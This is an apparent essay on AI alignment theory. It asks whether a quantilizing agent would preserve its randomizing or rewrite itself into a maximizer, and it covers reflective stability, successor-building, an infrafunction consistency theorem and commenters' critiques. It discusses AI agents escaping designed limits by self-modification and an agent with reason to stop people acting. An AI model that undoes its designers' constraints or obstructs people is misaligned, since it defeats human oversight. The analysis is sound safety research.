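Several of these steps apply at once to an agent that can change its own code. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, can in principle do this. If a quantilizer would use this ability to turn itself into a maximizer, its designers can infer little about what will happen from the guarantee for a single random draw.

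Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives the usual definitions. An agent is reflectively consistent in some respect if it approves of building a successor that thinks as it does in that respect. It is reflectively stable if it will build only successors of that kind. An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in its goal, because it builds only agents with the same goal. A satisficer, which accepts any plan with high enough expected utility, is consistent but not stable. It approves of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximizer, since that plan would also have high enough expected utility.

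Writers disagree about whether a quantilizer would remain a quantilizer. Demski and Garrabrant think it "has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds new agents. *Mild optimization* says such an agent "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer", and treats this as the most important idea in the design. They disagree partly because neither prediction is complete until someone specifies how the agent judges its successors. Suppose an agent facing the ten actions can let either a 0.3-quantilizer or a maximizer choose on its behalf.

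| How the agent judges a successor | Quantilizing successor | Maximizing successor | What it will build |
|---|---|---|---|
| By expected U | 9 | 10 | The maximizer |
| By whether expected U is at least 8 | Passes | Passes | Either one |
| By the lowest expected V, with a budget of 0.45 | 7.5 | 5.5 | The quantilizer |

An agent that judges by expected U has a reason to remove its randomizing, even if it has no other defect, while an agent that judges by the worst case has a reason to keep it. Both might quantilize identically over ordinary actions, so the designers couldn't tell them apart by watching those choices.

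MIRI answers the worry about delegation by describing another agent, which quantilizes over the decision to build a successor as it would over any other action. MIRI argues that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but is "not necessarily an effective way to quantilize". If the base distribution assigns probability r to building a maximizer, a q-quantilizer builds one with probability at most r/q, however high that action's utility under U. With r = 0.001 and q = 0.3, that limit is 1 in 300.

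This protection weakens with time, because a maximizer that judges successors by U will not turn itself back into a quantilizer. If the agent has a one in 300 chance of becoming a maximizer at each decision, it has a 96 per cent chance of becoming one within 1,000 decisions. MIRI's answer therefore works only if r is extremely small for an agent that makes many decisions, or if the designers apply the limit to the agent's whole course of action instead of to each decision.

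It is not obvious that r is small. A person can't rewrite their own brain as a maximizer, so that action may be absent from a base distribution that describes human behaviour. But people can build other agents. *Mild optimization* notes that even someone trying to avoid unreasonable effort might build an AI system to do the work, because that is easier. It adds that the change needn't be as dramatic as a full rewrite, because at many points in an agent's reasoning, taking the highest-ranked solution is just as easy as taking a random good one.

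### The dynamic-consistency theorem

The essay on infrafunctions contains the most developed argument that randomizing can survive self-modification. It argues against the standard objection's conclusion that every alignment proposal based on random behaviour is "guaranteed to fail". Its proposed agent evaluates lotteries with an infrafunction, which scores each lottery by its lowest expected value over a set of utility functions.

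Such an agent has a goal and pursues it as hard as it can, but the goal can favour randomizing. According to Icard, a way of scoring lotteries can strictly favour randomizing only if it scores some mixture higher than the average score of its parts. Expected U never does this, but the worst case does. With a budget of 0.45, always taking a8, a9 or a10 guarantees 3.5, 4.5 or 5.5 respectively, an average of 4.5, while an equal mixture of the three guarantees 7.5.

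This explains why the agent would choose to randomize at the start. The theorem shows that if the agent updates its infrafunction correctly, later observations give it no reason to switch to maximizing a single function.

Let h be what the agent has observed so far, and P(h) the probability of observing it. The agent's overall policy consists of what it does after h and what it does in every branch where h doesn't happen. To update, the agent takes each utility function V in its set and scores a continuation by

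P(h) × E[V | h] + (1 − P(h)) × E[V | not h].

The first term is V's expected value after h, multiplied by the probability of reaching h. The second is the other branches' contribution to V's expected value, given what the agent does in them. The updated infrafunction is the lowest value of this sum over all V in the set.

According to the theorem, if an agent maximizes the updated infrafunction after h, its overall policy is at least as good, by the original infrafunction, as if it had switched to maximizing any other infrafunction. Ordinary utility functions are infrafunctions too, so this covers an agent that considers rewriting itself as a standard maximizer.

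The sum is the expected V of the whole policy, counting every branch, so the lowest sum is the score that the original infrafunction gives the whole policy. With behaviour in the other branches held fixed, an agent that maximizes the lowest sum therefore also maximizes that score.

The ten actions show what the second term does. We can treat the quantilizer's draw as an observation. In this example, the agent has drawn a8 and is considering whether to take that action. The table compares an agent that looks only at this choice with one that also counts the draws on which it would have taken a9 or a10.

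| After drawing a8 | Guarantee for this choice alone | Guarantee with the other draws included |
|---|---|---|
| Take a8 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Take a9 instead | 4.5 | 6.33 |
| Take a10 instead | 5.5 | 6.67 |
| Draw again | 7.5 | 7.33 |

An agent that ignores the other draws prefers to draw again whichever action comes up, so it would never act. If it couldn't draw again, it would take a10, so in practice it would no longer randomize. The agent that includes the other draws takes a8, because switching to a10 here would amount to a policy of taking a10 two-thirds of the time, which guarantees only 9.67 − 3 = 6.67.

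### What the update costs

The agent in this example can easily include the other draws because it has just set up the lottery itself. In general, though, the update requires an agent to know what it would have done after observations it never made. This dependence can have odd results, and the essay calls it undesirable.

Suppose a fair coin decides which of two situations the agent will face. In both, it can choose A, which scores 10 under V1 and 0 under V2, or B, which scores 0 under V1 and 10 under V2. The coin lands tails. If the agent would have taken A on heads, its best choice now is B, which gives the whole policy an expected score of 5 under both functions. If it would have taken B on heads, its best choice now is A. The agent's choice on tails therefore depends on what it would have done on heads, even though heads didn't happen and its options are the same either way.

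The essay explains this behaviour as a sensible division of effort. If one utility function in the set does well in the other branches, the agent can mostly ignore it in this one and focus on those that are doing badly. But to do this, the agent has to work out what happens in the other branches. An agent with 10 actions and 20 possible observations has 10 options after it makes an observation, but 10^20 ways of assigning an action to every observation. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar complaint about updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses its reactions to all possible observations in advance. They object that this choice is much harder and that the agent has to make it earlier, when it is less capable.

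The theorem also assumes that the environment is known and that the agent can find the best continuation exactly. The essay claims only that dynamic consistency is necessary for an agent to leave its goal alone, not that it is sufficient.

### What the assumed bound hides

A commenter likes infrafunctions but thinks the essay gives the wrong reason why they help with self-modification. The commenter says the essay has "hidden most of the difficulty" in the assumption that U is close to V on average under the base distribution, which is the shortfall budget in another form.

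The argument is that an ordinary quantilizer is already stable if this assumption holds. Suppose it chooses a complete plan once and then follows it. If a plan builds another optimizer that does great harm by the true utility, the plan has an enormous shortfall. It must therefore be very rare under the base distribution, or the average shortfall would exceed the budget. A quantilizer can raise a plan's probability by a factor of at most 1/q, so it will rarely follow this one.

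For example, if building a maximizer leads to a shortfall of 1,000, a budget of 0.45 implies that such plans make up at most 0.045 per cent of the base distribution. The 0.3-quantilizer then follows one with a probability of at most 0.15 per cent. But this conclusion nearly restates the premise, because designers who assert the budget have already asserted that plans to build harmful maximizers are very rare in the base distribution. The theorem doesn't help them find out whether this is true.

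The commenter doubts that this assumption holds for any simple base distribution. Building an optimizer is the default way to achieve something difficult, so plans that build one tend to have high U. If these plans make up 1 per cent of the base distribution and rank above everything else, the 0.01-quantilizer always picks one of them. They alone then contribute 10 to the average shortfall, far above the assumed 0.45, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

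Another participant in the discussion imagined a base distribution that describes an agent already known to be acceptably safe. The commenter asked in reply how anyone could know this without running the agent many times, which would also sample its most dangerous behaviour.

The commenter's best guess at a remedy is to draw simple, conservative boundaries around familiar situations and plans, and have the agent assume a much worse possible V whenever it crosses one. An infrafunction can represent many such boundaries. It can also be used to judge a successor by the unfamiliar situations the successor would bring about, which an agent that only checks its own actions might miss. But an agent that dislikes unfamiliar situations, whoever causes them, has a reason to stop people from causing them, and the commenter thinks this disadvantage is unavoidable.

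The commenter also questions whether dynamic consistency has much to do with the original worry. The theorem is about which function the agent maximizes after an observation. An agent could keep its infrafunction forever and still build a separate machine that maximizes U. Whether it would depends on how the utility functions in its set score the machine's effects, which again depends on the assumed bound.

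### Predicting an agent and evaluating it

The critics' best reply is to grant that the designers care about V, but argue that if a capable agent treats U as its goal, dominance in terms of U predicts its behaviour. Such an agent will see its own randomizing as a defect and remove it when it can. Appealing to V doesn't answer this argument, because V plays no part in the agent's decision.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* supports a cautious version of this prediction. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. But if people can't see a powerful AI system waste anything by the standard of its own goals, he argues, it must look coherent to them, even if it has inefficiencies they can't notice. A quantilizer with U as its goal would be wasteful in a way that both people and the agent could easily see, and a capable agent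 would probably eliminate that kind of waste first.

The prediction holds only if the agent judges its method of choosing by U, can change that method, and acts on that judgement instead of quantilizing over the decision to change. Whether a particular system meets these conditions depends on how designers build or train it, and neither the averaging proof nor any coherence argument establishes that it does. An agent that evaluates successors by an infrafunction fails the first condition even if it ranks its ordinary actions by U.

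The change could be good or bad, depending on how likely the hidden flaw is. Suppose the agent facing the ten actions meets all the conditions and turns itself from a 0.3-quantilizer into a maximizer. If a10 has a 10 per cent chance of having the hidden flaw, the change lowers expected V from 8 to 7. If the chance is 2 per cent, the change raises expected V from 8.8 to 9.4. We would predict the change in both cases because the agent considers only U, but the designers should welcome it only in the second.

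The standard objection therefore depends on a value judgment that its proof doesn't establish. Proposals based on randomizing are "guaranteed to fail" only if something is lost when the agent stops randomizing, that is, if the quantilizer was better than the maximizer by the designers' standards. If a critic says that quantilizers are worse than maximizers for the designers, and also that it would be a disaster if they turned into maximizers, the critic is using a different utility function for each claim.

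Defenders of quantilizers can make the opposite mistake. A proof that the quantilizer has a higher expected V, or a better guarantee, gives the designers a reason to want the agent to keep randomizing, but it gives the agent a reason to do so only if the agent considers V, or uncertainty about V, when it judges successors.
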